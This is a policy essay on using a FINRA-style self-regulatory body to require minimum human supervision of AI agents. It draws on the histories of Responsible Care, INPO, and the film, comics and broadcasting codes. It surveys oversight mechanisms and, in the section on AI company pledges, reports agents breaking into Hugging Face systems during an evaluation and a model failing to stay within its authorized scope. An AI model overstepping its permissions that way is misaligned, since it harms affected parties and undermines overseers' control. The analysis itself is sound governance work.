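# Self-Regulatory Organizations as a Model for Minimum Human Supervision of AI Agents

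## What self-regulatory organizations do, and what supervising an AI agent means

A self-regulatory organization, or SRO, is an industry body that writes rules for its members and can penalize those who break them. Stockbrokers in the United States have one, and so do the companies that run the electric grid. "Self-regulation" here has an early twentieth-century meaning, which the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* gives as control or supervision from within, particularly of a business. In 2026 several AI executives and US officials took up the idea of a similar body for artificial intelligence, mainly to test new models. Such a body might also set and enforce a minimum of human supervision for AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks on their own. Whether it could do so depends partly on what SROs already do and partly on what supervising an agent involves.

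### Five functions

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) defines a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) as a private body that writes and enforces an industry's rules under the supervision of a government agency. Membership is mandatory, the industry funds the body, and the agency can direct or veto its actions. Congress has used this design for the main American SROs, which cover stockbroking, futures trading, grid reliability and horse racing.

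A self-regulatory organization typically admits members, writes rules, examines members, disciplines them, and excludes the worst. Federal law on stockbrokers covers all five functions. Under the section of the U.S. Code on registered securities associations, an association must open its membership to brokers and dealers that have registered with the government, must turn away those that have not, and may refuse a firm with a disqualifying record. Existing members therefore have no general right to keep out a rival. The association's rules must aim to prevent fraud and protect investors, and they may not fix commissions. The association must be able to enforce compliance, which it does partly through examinations, and it must follow a fair procedure when it punishes anyone. Penalties include censure, fines, limits on a firm's activities, suspension, and expulsion.

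The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this work for brokerage. It covers broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. In 2025 it had 3,184 member firms, 2,832 of them small, and 639,723 registered representatives, the licensed individuals who work for those firms (Sokobin, 2026, *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot*). It is funded mainly by regulatory fees on member firms, charges for particular services and data, and payments from other regulators for contract work (FINRA, 2026, *2026 Industry Snapshot*). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, oversees FINRA. FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, and most take effect only once the SEC approves them or lets its deadlines pass (U.S. Code, *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*).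 A firm must register with FINRA to do securities business with the investing public, so expulsion puts it out of that business.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does similar work for the electric grid, but its authority over companies comes from a different source. The U.S. Code section on electric reliability covers all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system, which includes the interconnected transmission network and the generation that keeps it reliable, but not local distribution lines. They must comply whether or not they have joined any organization. End users of electricity pay the charges. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees NERC. It approves each standard before it takes effect, can send one back, and can order NERC to propose one on a specific matter. Either body may penalize a violator, as FERC explains, and FERC can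 review NERC's penalties. The statute provides for penalties and limits on a company's activities but does not mention expulsion. Expelling a utility would probably do the most harm to the people who depend on it for power.

### Who can punish a violator

Industries also make rules without statutory backing, and this is often called "self-regulation" too. Four arrangements need separate names because they differ in who can respond to a violation.

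| Arrangement | Where the rule comes from | Who can punish a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | A company's own public commitment | Nobody, by legal penalty; the company can change or drop the pledge |
| Industry code | A trade body's rules for its members | The trade body, by withholding its approval or ending membership |
| Rules enforced by contract | The terms of a business whose service others need | That business, by charging penalties or cutting off service |
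| Supervised SRO | An industry body's rules, with a government agency's approval | The SRO, and the agency above it |

Federal AI policy in the United States still falls mostly in the first row. *United States*, Jonathan Tam's survey of the country's AI safety requirements, counts the White House Accord on Super Intelligence among the voluntary, industry-led safeguards that the administration has favored. Bills in Congress would require audits and incident reports, but none had become law by late November 2026. The old Hollywood production code is an example of an industry code, and the rules card networks impose on shops are an example of enforcement by contract.

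These categories overlap. Early American stock exchanges were typically voluntary associations whose rules counted as a contract that each member had accepted, so they belonged to two rows. A trade body's code can also constrain a firm more than a statute does if no one will buy from firms outside it. A supervised SRO differs from the other arrangements because a company cannot escape its rules by resigning and carrying on as before, and because a public agency is accountable for the result.

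### An agent that pays invoices

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, whereas an ordinary chatbot produces text for a person to use. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an article for FINRA's member firms, Greg Ruppert describes agents as systems that can complete tasks without human intervention and without predefined rules for each step.

Suppose a manufacturer receives 400 invoices a day. A chatbot could summarize each invoice for a clerk, who would decide whether to pay it. An agent could open the email, read the invoice, find the matching purchase order, check that the goods arrived, and instruct the bank to pay. The company that built the agent's underlying AI model is the developer, and the manufacturer, which uses the agent in its business, is the deployer.

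Some of the risks Ruppert lists could arise here. The agent might pay a forged invoice that no person looked at. It might exceed its authority, such as by accepting a supplier's new payment terms when its job was only to pay. If the agent takes a long chain of steps, an accountant may be unable to work out why it made a particular payment.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behavior. For the invoice agent, this wide definition covers at least four practices, which catch different mistakes and cost different amounts.

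The manufacturer could require a clerk to approve each payment after checking the supplier, amount and bank account, so a forged invoice would have to get past a person before any money moves. At thirty seconds each, 400 invoices would take three hours and twenty minutes a day. The clerk also has to catch the agent's errors while relying on it to clear her backlog. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is about this double role of user and overseer. If the agent asks for approval only after an irreversible step, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes the exchange as notification rather than control.

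Live monitoring lets the agent pay on its own while someone watches and can stop it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats real-time monitoring and the ability to override the agent as part of meaningful oversight, but doubts that this is achievable when agents work at superhuman speed and scale. An agent that sends 400 payments in a minute will finish before anyone can stop it, and the payments may be impossible to reverse. The software must therefore be able to stop the agent too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes two mechanisms for this. One revokes the agent's permission in the middle of a task, and the other is a control point that can block an individual call to a tool such as the bank's payment system. A consent screen at the start of the job provides neither. The paper links both mechanisms to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires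 that people can oversee, intervene in and interrupt high-risk systems. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists what happens after someone uses an off switch as an open question. For example, if the agent is stopped after paying half the suppliers, someone has to find out which ones were paid.

Reviewing a sample of payments afterwards takes less work. An accountant might pull fifty payments every Friday and compare them with the paperwork. With 2,000 payments in a five-day week, that sample has a 2.5 percent chance of including any one forged invoice. It is more likely to catch a repeated mistake. If the agent makes the same mistake in one payment out of a hundred, one week's sample has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one case, and four weeks of samples have about an 87 percent chance. The money may be gone by then, but the manufacturer can correct the agent. *Externalization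 in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a variant in which the agent does its work and a person inspects the result before the system commits it. The manufacturer could, for example, hold a batch of payments overnight for inspection.

Limits on permissions work without anyone watching the agent. The manufacturer can cap each payment at $5,000, confine the agent to suppliers already on file, and deny it any means of changing an account number. People exercise their judgment when they set the limits. Deployers can also combine limits with approval by using what *Externalization in LLM Agents* calls escalation triggers. The agent runs alone until it encounters sensitive data, reaches an irreversible operation or has low confidence, and then it stops and asks. A supplier's new bank details would be an obvious trigger. The same review treats autonomy as a setting that an operator adjusts for each task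 and each tool. A rule that required "supervised agents" without specifying which actions to supervise would therefore leave it largely unclear what supervision was required.

The deployer cannot do all of this alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the mechanisms that let an agent pause and ask for a person, and leaves deployers to choose the mix of approval, monitoring and later review according to risk and reversibility. If the developer provided no way for the agent to pause, the manufacturer's clerk will receive no requests to approve.

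### What makes a rule a minimum

A minimum supervision rule sets a binding floor for how people must approve, watch, stop or review an agent's actions. Ruppert's article, which carries a disclaimer that it creates no new legal or regulatory requirements, can recommend best practices without anyone having to prove that a firm doesn't follow them. But a minimum applies to every firm, including the least careful, and an examiner has to be able to show that a firm fell short. This favors modest, checkable terms, such as requiring a named person to approve every payment to a new bank account, over terms like "robust oversight", which are much harder to check.

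Firms may do more than the minimum requires. The grid statute is similar in one respect. It requires standards that provide an "adequate level of reliability", but lets New York State set rules for greater reliability within its borders as long as they do not reduce reliability elsewhere.

Setting the minimum at as much supervision as possible would be a mistake. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that having a person at every step can defeat the purpose of using an agent. Review can also get worse when approval requests become too frequent or leave too little time, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026). For example, a clerk who reviews only the ten most unusual invoices each day may well stop more fraud than one who reviews all 400.

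It is much less clear how much supervision the minimum should require. The examples in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* suggest that people add most at decision points and anomalies, but the paper states that they do not establish the right threshold, especially when one operator supervises many agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also leaves open how to balance too many prompts against too few. An SRO that wrote a precise threshold into its rules today would be partly guessing. Supervision is also hard to measure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends judging it by what reviewers detect, how well they intervene and the burden on them, because the mere presence of an approval button proves little. Examiners will find these harder to check than whether a button exists.

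### Testing a model is not supervising an agent

Testing a model before release and supervising an agent in use are different duties. Before a model goes on sale, its developer must pass tests of what the model can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a computer network. The deployer must supervise what a particular agent does in a particular business, with the permissions that business gave it, for as long as the agent runs. The manufacturer's agent could run on a model that passed every safety test and still have unlimited access to the company's bank account with nobody reviewing the payments.

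The 2026 proposals for an AI body focus mainly on testing. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet the safety of AI models. Thomas finds rough agreement among the proposals that frontier models, the most advanced ones, should meet standards set by the body before deployment. The idea was still only a proposal in December, when Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, listed a FINRA-style body among several suggestions, alongside mandatory pre-deployment testing. Thomas would also have examiners review a developer's monitoring after release. But the members of his SRO are the developers of the largest models, so a manufacturer with an invoice agent would not be a member.

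FINRA, the model for these proposals, has both kinds of duty toward human brokers. It administers the qualification exams that people must pass before they sell securities, and it examines the firms they work for. A brokerage must still supervise a broker who has passed the exam.

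## Deciding whether voluntary pledges are enough

If it works, a voluntary pledge is the easiest way to get people to supervise AI agents, because no legislature has to pass a law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that pledges also let companies try different methods and follow the same ones in several countries. An industry needs an SRO only if companies are likely to break their pledges, which depends largely on what a company gains by breaking one while its competitors keep theirs.

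### What a firm gains by cutting supervision

Suppose that two firms, A and B, sell agents that pay invoices, and both have pledged to keep trained staff watching the agents and checking risky payments. In this hypothetical example, supervision costs a firm $3 million a year. It also prevents some of the scandals that would scare customers away from invoice agents in general, so each firm that supervises adds $2 million a year to its own revenue and $2 million to its rival's. The table shows each firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, compared with a market in which neither firm supervises.

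| | B supervises | B cuts supervision |
|---|---|---|
| A supervises | A +1, B +1 | A −1, B +2 |
| A cuts supervision | A +2, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

Both firms do better if both supervise than if neither does. But whatever B does, A earns $1 million more by cutting supervision, because it saves $3 million and loses only $2 million. B faces the same choice, so both cut and end up with nothing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here because much of the harm from poor supervision falls on the whole industry, a feature of self-regulation that *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) also stresses.

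A pledge changes none of these payoffs unless breaking it costs something. A firm that cares only about money will keep supervising if:

(chance of detection × penalty) + other losses > saving from cutting supervision

"Other losses" means what the firm loses by cutting supervision even if nobody fines it, such as customers who leave and the cost of its own agents' mistakes. In the example, the firm saves $3 million and has other losses of $2 million, so the expected penalty has to exceed $1 million. The penalty itself must therefore be more than $10 million if an examiner would catch one cheat in ten, or more than $2 million if the examiner would catch half.

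Breaking a voluntary pledge carries no legal penalty, so a firm that cuts supervision faces only the other losses, which vary a lot between firms. If A is a famous company that would lose $4 million a year by cutting supervision, it will supervise without the threat of a fine. B can then cut its own supervision and still benefit from A's.

A also can't easily tell what B is doing. B can show visitors a room full of reviewers who may just click "approve" without reading the payments. A might protect itself with a clause that releases it from its pledge if a rival moves ahead. This makes sense for A, which would otherwise lose $1 million a year while B cheats. The clause might even deter B, if B expects A to notice quickly. Suppose both firms look five years ahead. If B cheats and A responds after one year, B earns $2 million and then nothing, compared with $5 million over five years of honest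 supervision. If A takes three years to notice, B earns $6 million, so cheating is more profitable. But the clause may also release A when nobody has cheated, because a rival can move ahead by having better engineers.

Pledges may also attract companies with poor practices, which have more to gain from looking like everyone else. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes membership in a self-regulatory program as a possible "smoke screen". After an accident, for example, a member can claim that it followed accepted industry practice, and outsiders who cannot inspect the members have trouble telling which ones take their pledges seriously.

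### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

The chemical industry tried this sort of pledge for years. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favorable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's American trade association made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. They required companies to reduce waste but did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress every year, and submitted the results with its chief executive's signature. One board member called the association's approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders,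 but it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes when King and Lenox studied it.

King and Lenox used emissions data that plants must report to the federal government, covering 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. They then looked at which firms had joined and whether members improved faster than nonmembers.

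Large and well-known firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, as one would expect of firms with more reputation to lose, and so were firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business. Members then reduced their relative pollution more slowly than nonmembers. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test draws only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore decent evidence that the program didn't speed up improvement and weaker evidence that it slowed improvement. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a simple before-and-after comparison could have made the program look successful.

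Perhaps the firms that joined were the ones that found it hardest to clean up, in which case members would lag behind even if the program helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by using factors that affect whether a firm joins but don't directly affect a given plant's pollution. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining takes less extra effort, so all of its plants become more likely to be in the program. But that pressure does not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another.

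Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so this increase would cancel roughly four years of progress. In the earlier version, which had a smaller sample, they found no average reduction in pollution relative to output, and an increase only in some specifications. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the program failed to reduce pollution, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

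The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3 percent, or about three per 100 plants a year. Matching members with similar nonmembers gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. The compliance condition may explain why the program did better here. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and gets on the news, so the company has plenty to lose even without a fine, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm other people. The same difference could arise with AI agents. A manufacturer loses its own money when its agent pays a forged invoice, but if the agent leaks a supplier's bank details, the supplier bears much of the harm. A pledge is probably more reliable in the first case.

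From 2005, the program required members to get third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants over 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents. These results do not prove that certification did nothing, but they are what the condition predicts if inspectors are more likely to catch a violator but the penalty stays close to zero.

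Some later findings were more favorable. King reported in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced the generation of toxic chemicals, and that Responsible Care had raised chemical firms' share prices by easing public concern. The second finding is only partly encouraging, since a firm's share price can rise without the firm cleaning up its own plants.

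### Why peer pressure worked better for nuclear operators

American nuclear power plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO regularly sends teams of about 20 people to inspect plants. It then grades every plant at a conference of utility chief executives, according to Oil & Gas Journal. An industry executive told Claims Journal in 2010 that when INPO's CEO calls, "you call him back immediately."

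*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the best-known account of INPO's success. As the title suggests, a serious accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public and the government against all the operators, so each had a strong reason to care about the worst one. But chemical companies had a shared reputation too, and Rees pointed to several other differences between the industries, which King and Lenox summarize. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and government regulation reduced the competition between them. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice chose to reveal its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

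These differences affect every part of the compliance condition. Inspectors were likely to detect a badly run plant, a shutdown would cost its owner a great deal of money, and weaker competition reduced the reward for cutting corners. In a presentation on why INPO worked, James Ellis, who led it, also listed insurance rates among the sources of accountability. Chief executives therefore had financial reasons to avoid a low grade, in addition to the embarrassment.

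It is hard to say how much of the improvement in nuclear safety INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to adopt a program at the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. The case for INPO therefore relies on Rees's detailed history rather than on comparisons between members and nonmembers, which exist for Responsible Care.

INPO also became a candidate model for offshore drilling after the 2010 BP oil spill. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling argued that self-policing should supplement government oversight but could not replace it. Its report said the oil industry's trade body had for years resisted a mandatory safety-management system in favor of voluntary practices. The government announced a mandatory system only after the spill. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a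 leader in safety* pointed out a problem with copying INPO: American nuclear reactors operated on only 66 sites, under 26 utilities.

There are also few developers of the most advanced AI models, so their chief executives could plausibly meet and shame one another into keeping their pledges. But these developers compete hard, and they have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ready to step in if self-regulation fails. Far too many companies deploy agents for their chief executives to hold such a meeting.

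### What AI companies have done with their pledges

The AI industry's record is shorter and messier. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' public documents through the end of 2024 for evidence of compliance. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had had only about five months to comply. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

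A zero may only mean that a company published nothing. Companies have security reasons not to reveal how they protect their model weights, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure. A high score is also ambiguous, because the company might have done the same things without a pledge. The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. This may be because firms with more reputation at stake keep their pledges better, or just because they publish more.

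The wording of the commitments left loopholes. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than the current industry frontier, so a company slightly behind the leader could keep releasing models that it didn't cover. The September version instead applied to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. None of the eight commitments required people to supervise agents in use.

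Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a clearer case of competition weakening a pledge. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This matches firm A's choice in the payoff table, where it refuses to supervise alone because it would lose $1 million. The change broke no law, and no outside body could penalize Anthropic for it.

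But later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models and shelved a model planned for public release in October. That model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

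These pauses are evidence that competition does not always eliminate a company's caution, since the companies chose to delay even though delays put them at a competitive disadvantage. However, several of the pauses followed embarrassing incidents, when another failure would have been more damaging than usual. The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and when to resume. Their behavior in a crisis provides little evidence about how they supervise routine work, such as when a tired reviewer approves 200 payments without reading them.

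### The White House Accord and the Paris call

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Accord is one page long and voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

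- Internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including controls to stop them from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

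The Accord could make it more likely that someone discovers a lapse. But it sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies with clean reports may have passed quite different tests. If the auditor's report goes only to the board, rivals and customers will not learn much from it. The signatories did agree to meet to establish standards and best practices. They also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

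The White House announced dates for some of this work on December 3, CNA reported. By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

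The January milestone comes closest to a minimum supervision rule. Controls that stop a model from entering systems it shouldn't are part of supervising an agent, and a written standard at least gives an auditor something to check. But the White House described the standards as "minimum internal standards", so six companies could each set a different minimum and still meet the deadline. A company that missed the deadline would face some bad publicity but no legal penalty.

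In November 2026, six countries and 10 AI companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The countries were Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The absence of Google and Meta matters because a signatory that shuts down a system may lose customers to a rival that did not sign.

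Neither agreement would do much to make the manufacturer supervise its invoice agent. The manufacturer is not a signatory, few people outside its industry have heard of it, and no auditor checks whether its clerk reads the payments. It will supervise the agent if it expects the agent's mistakes to cost it more than the clerk does. Where the mistakes mainly hurt other people, it needs another reason, such as a penalty. A trade body can sometimes impose a penalty without a statute by controlling access to the market, as trade bodies once did through the film, broadcasting and comics codes.

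## Controlling access to the market, as film, broadcasting and comics codes once did

Exclusion power is the ability to keep firms that break the rules out of the market. A trade body has this power if its members, or businesses that cooperate with them, control the route to customers. The power is stronger the more a violator loses by taking the next-best route. A film can play elsewhere if only a few theaters refuse it, but it will lose most of its audience if nearly all the big theaters do.

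The American film and comics codes controlled access to their markets for decades, and they weakened after they lost that control. The broadcasting code never had much control over market access.

### The film industry's Production Code

The Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, the big studios' trade association, adopted its Production Code in March 1930. The code barred profanity, nudity, romance between black and white characters, and "sex perversion", which in practice included any suggestion of homosexuality. It also barred stories in which crime went unpunished. The studios hoped the code would spare them government censorship, which several states already practiced and the Supreme Court had allowed since 1915.

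For four years the studios largely ignored the code. A small staff had to review about 500 films a year and could only ask for cuts, and a studio that objected could appeal to a panel of other studios. Racy films also sold well during the Depression, when the studios badly needed the money.

In 1934 the Catholic Church organized the Legion of Decency, whose members promised to avoid indecent films. About 20 million Catholics lived in the United States, so a boycott could hurt the film industry. That June the association created the Production Code Administration (PCA), headed by Joseph Breen, and required a seal of approval for every film released from July 1. Members agreed to a $25,000 fine for showing an unsealed film in any theater affiliated with them. *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), a series of US government monographs, remarked that companies were likely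 to break a simple pledge, but that the fine gave the code "definite teeth". The large companies controlled 2,800 theaters, a minority of the country's total that included most of the big-city theaters where new films were shown first. The monograph judged that a first-class independent film would fail financially without access to these theaters.

The studios had reasons to cooperate with the PCA besides the fine. Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, describes a letter Breen sent in August 1939 to Harry Cohn, head of Columbia Pictures, about a script for a remake of *The Front Page*. Breen found most of it acceptable and warned Cohn about material that British censors would reject. Advice like this could save a studio from recutting a finished film. Koppes, in *Show Stoppers*, argues that the PCA was also crucial to keeping order in Hollywood and fending off government control.

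According to a 1944 foreword to the code, reprinted in *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, American films followed the code "with few exceptions", as did most foreign films shown in American theaters. The industry was describing itself, but a film without the seal would have been easy to spot.

Two Supreme Court decisions then weakened the code. The first, *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc* (1948), concerned how studios distributed and exhibited films, not the Production Code itself. The Court held that studios could have to give up theater interests they had used to suppress competition, even if they had acquired those interests lawfully. Under a consent judgment from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *United States v Paramount Pictures Inc et al*, Paramount agreed to separate all its American theaters from the rest of its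 business. The judgment also required the disposal of interests in at least 774 theaters. The case took away the code's main sanction, because a theater company with no studio to protect could show an unsealed film if it expected to sell enough tickets.

The second decision was *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* in 1952. New York had banned an Italian film, *The Miracle*, as sacrilegious, and the Court ruled that the First Amendment protects films. Private bodies like the PCA could still refuse a seal, but government censorship became much less of a threat, and the studios had wanted a code in large part to avoid it.

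United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about seduction, without a seal in 1953, and *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict, without one in 1955. Both did well at the box office. In 1966 MGM, one of the studios that had once owned theaters, released *Blow-Up* without a seal through a subsidiary. The association replaced the code with age ratings in November 1968.

The code lasted for twenty years after the Paramount decision forced the studios to give up their theaters, partly because the association loosened the rules and partly because many theater owners still preferred films that wouldn't cause trouble locally. But the PCA could no longer stop a distributor that was willing to release a film without its approval.

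### The Comics Code and its distributors

Comic book publishers adopted their code in 1954, when a Senate subcommittee was holding hearings on whether comics encouraged juvenile delinquency. Their trade association set up the Comics Code Authority, which screened each comic for violence, horror, sympathetic criminals and other forbidden material. Comics that passed could carry its seal on the cover.

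The Authority had no legal power over publishers, but most distributors refused to carry comics without its seal, and newsstands depended on distributors. Dell, one of the largest publishers, did not join and still reached the newsstands. It published comics with Disney characters, which parents already trusted. Distributors apparently cared more about avoiding public anger than about supporting the Authority, so a publisher with a good enough reputation could sell comics without the seal.

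In 1971 Marvel published an anti-drug story in *The Amazing Spider-Man* without the Authority's seal. Stan Lee had written it at the request of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, but the Authority refused the seal because the story showed drug use. The three issues, with cover dates from May to July, sold well. The Authority had already relaxed some of its rules on crime that January, and it relaxed the drug rule later in the year. Distributors had proved less certain to refuse unsealed comics than they had seemed, at least for a popular title, but the code survived for another forty years.

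Specialist comic shops did more lasting damage to the Authority's power. From the 1970s they let publishers reach readers without going through newsstand distributors. Their customers were often older and came specifically to buy comics, so shop owners had little need for a seal that reassured parents. Marvel left and set up its own ratings in 2001, after the Authority refused to approve an issue of *X-Force* because of its violence. DC and Archie dropped the seal in January 2011, which ended the code.

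### The broadcasters' codes

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), which already had a radio code, issued a television code that ran from 1952 to 1983. The television code covered program content, such as profanity and cruelty, and limited advertising. About two-thirds of television stations subscribed to it when it first appeared, while fewer than half had subscribed to the radio code.

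The US Department of Justice noted in its 1979 complaint against the NAB that subscription to the NAB's code was not mandatory. A subscriber that broke the rules risked losing the right to display the NAB's seal, but it kept its license, transmitter and network programs, and viewers could still watch it. Losing the seal was a small penalty compared with the commercial networks' advertising revenue, which the complaint put at more than $3.2 billion in 1977.

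The code may have had more force when the government backed it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed the stations, encouraged a policy in the 1970s of keeping early-evening programs suitable for families. In *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC*, the trial judge, Ferguson (1976), wrote that the networks, the FCC and the NAB had agreed to let the NAB's review board act as "a national board of censors". A higher court later overturned his decision on jurisdictional grounds. But if his account of the facts was right, stations had a stronger reason than the seal to follow the policy, because the FCC could make it harder for them to keep their licenses.

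The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) describes the three kinds of advertising rule that the department challenged. One capped the minutes of commercials per hour. Another limited how many announcements could run in a row and how often they could interrupt a program, which in effect set a minimum length of 30 seconds for a commercial. The last, the "multiple product" rule, barred an advertiser from promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds, so a company with two such products had to buy either a full minute or two separate commercials.

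In March 1982, Greene ruled in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* that the multiple product rule was unlawful and left the other rules for trial. The NAB settled that July. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982), entered on November 23 without a trial or any admission of wrongdoing, barred the NAB from enforcing all the challenged rules. It let each station set its own advertising limits and did not affect the code's program standards, but the NAB abandoned the whole code.

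### Did competition end these codes?

Competition alone can't explain why the codes failed when they did, because studios and comics publishers had competed with each other throughout the years when their codes held. People often say that a firm that follows restrictive rules will eventually lose to one that doesn't, but something else must have changed for that to explain the timing. The table lists the main pressures separately.

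| Code | Competition | Court rulings | Public taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Television and foreign films drew audiences away | Studios lost their theaters, and films gained First Amendment protection | Audiences paid to see films without a seal |
| Comics | Specialist shops offered another route to readers | No decisive ruling | Older readers wanted stories that the code forbade |
| Television | No clear role | The antitrust case ended the advertising limits | No clear role |

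Competition explains more about the decline of the comics code than about the decline of the film or television codes, although the competition that mattered was between newsstands and specialist shops. It explains very little in television, where the NAB gave up its code because the Justice Department sued over the code's restrictions on competition, rather than because many stations left.

The decline of the film code is harder to attribute to one cause. Television gave the studios a reason to offer something people couldn't see at home, and audiences had become more tolerant, so releasing a film without a seal became profitable once the court decisions made it possible. If the studios had kept their theaters, they could have shut out *The Moon Is Blue*, but they might also have relaxed their own code once they saw how much money such films could make. It's therefore hard to say how long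 the code would have lasted without the Paramount decision.

*Self-Regulation and the Media* (Campbell, 1999) lists five factors that may explain whether self-regulation works: industry incentives, the government's ability to regulate, measurable standards, public participation, and industry structure. The first two fit the film code well, since the studios cared less about policing themselves once the government had less power to censor them. The power to control access to the market depends mostly on industry structure. Campbell concludes that self-regulation in the media rarely lives up to the claims made for it, though it has sometimes usefully supplemented government regulation.

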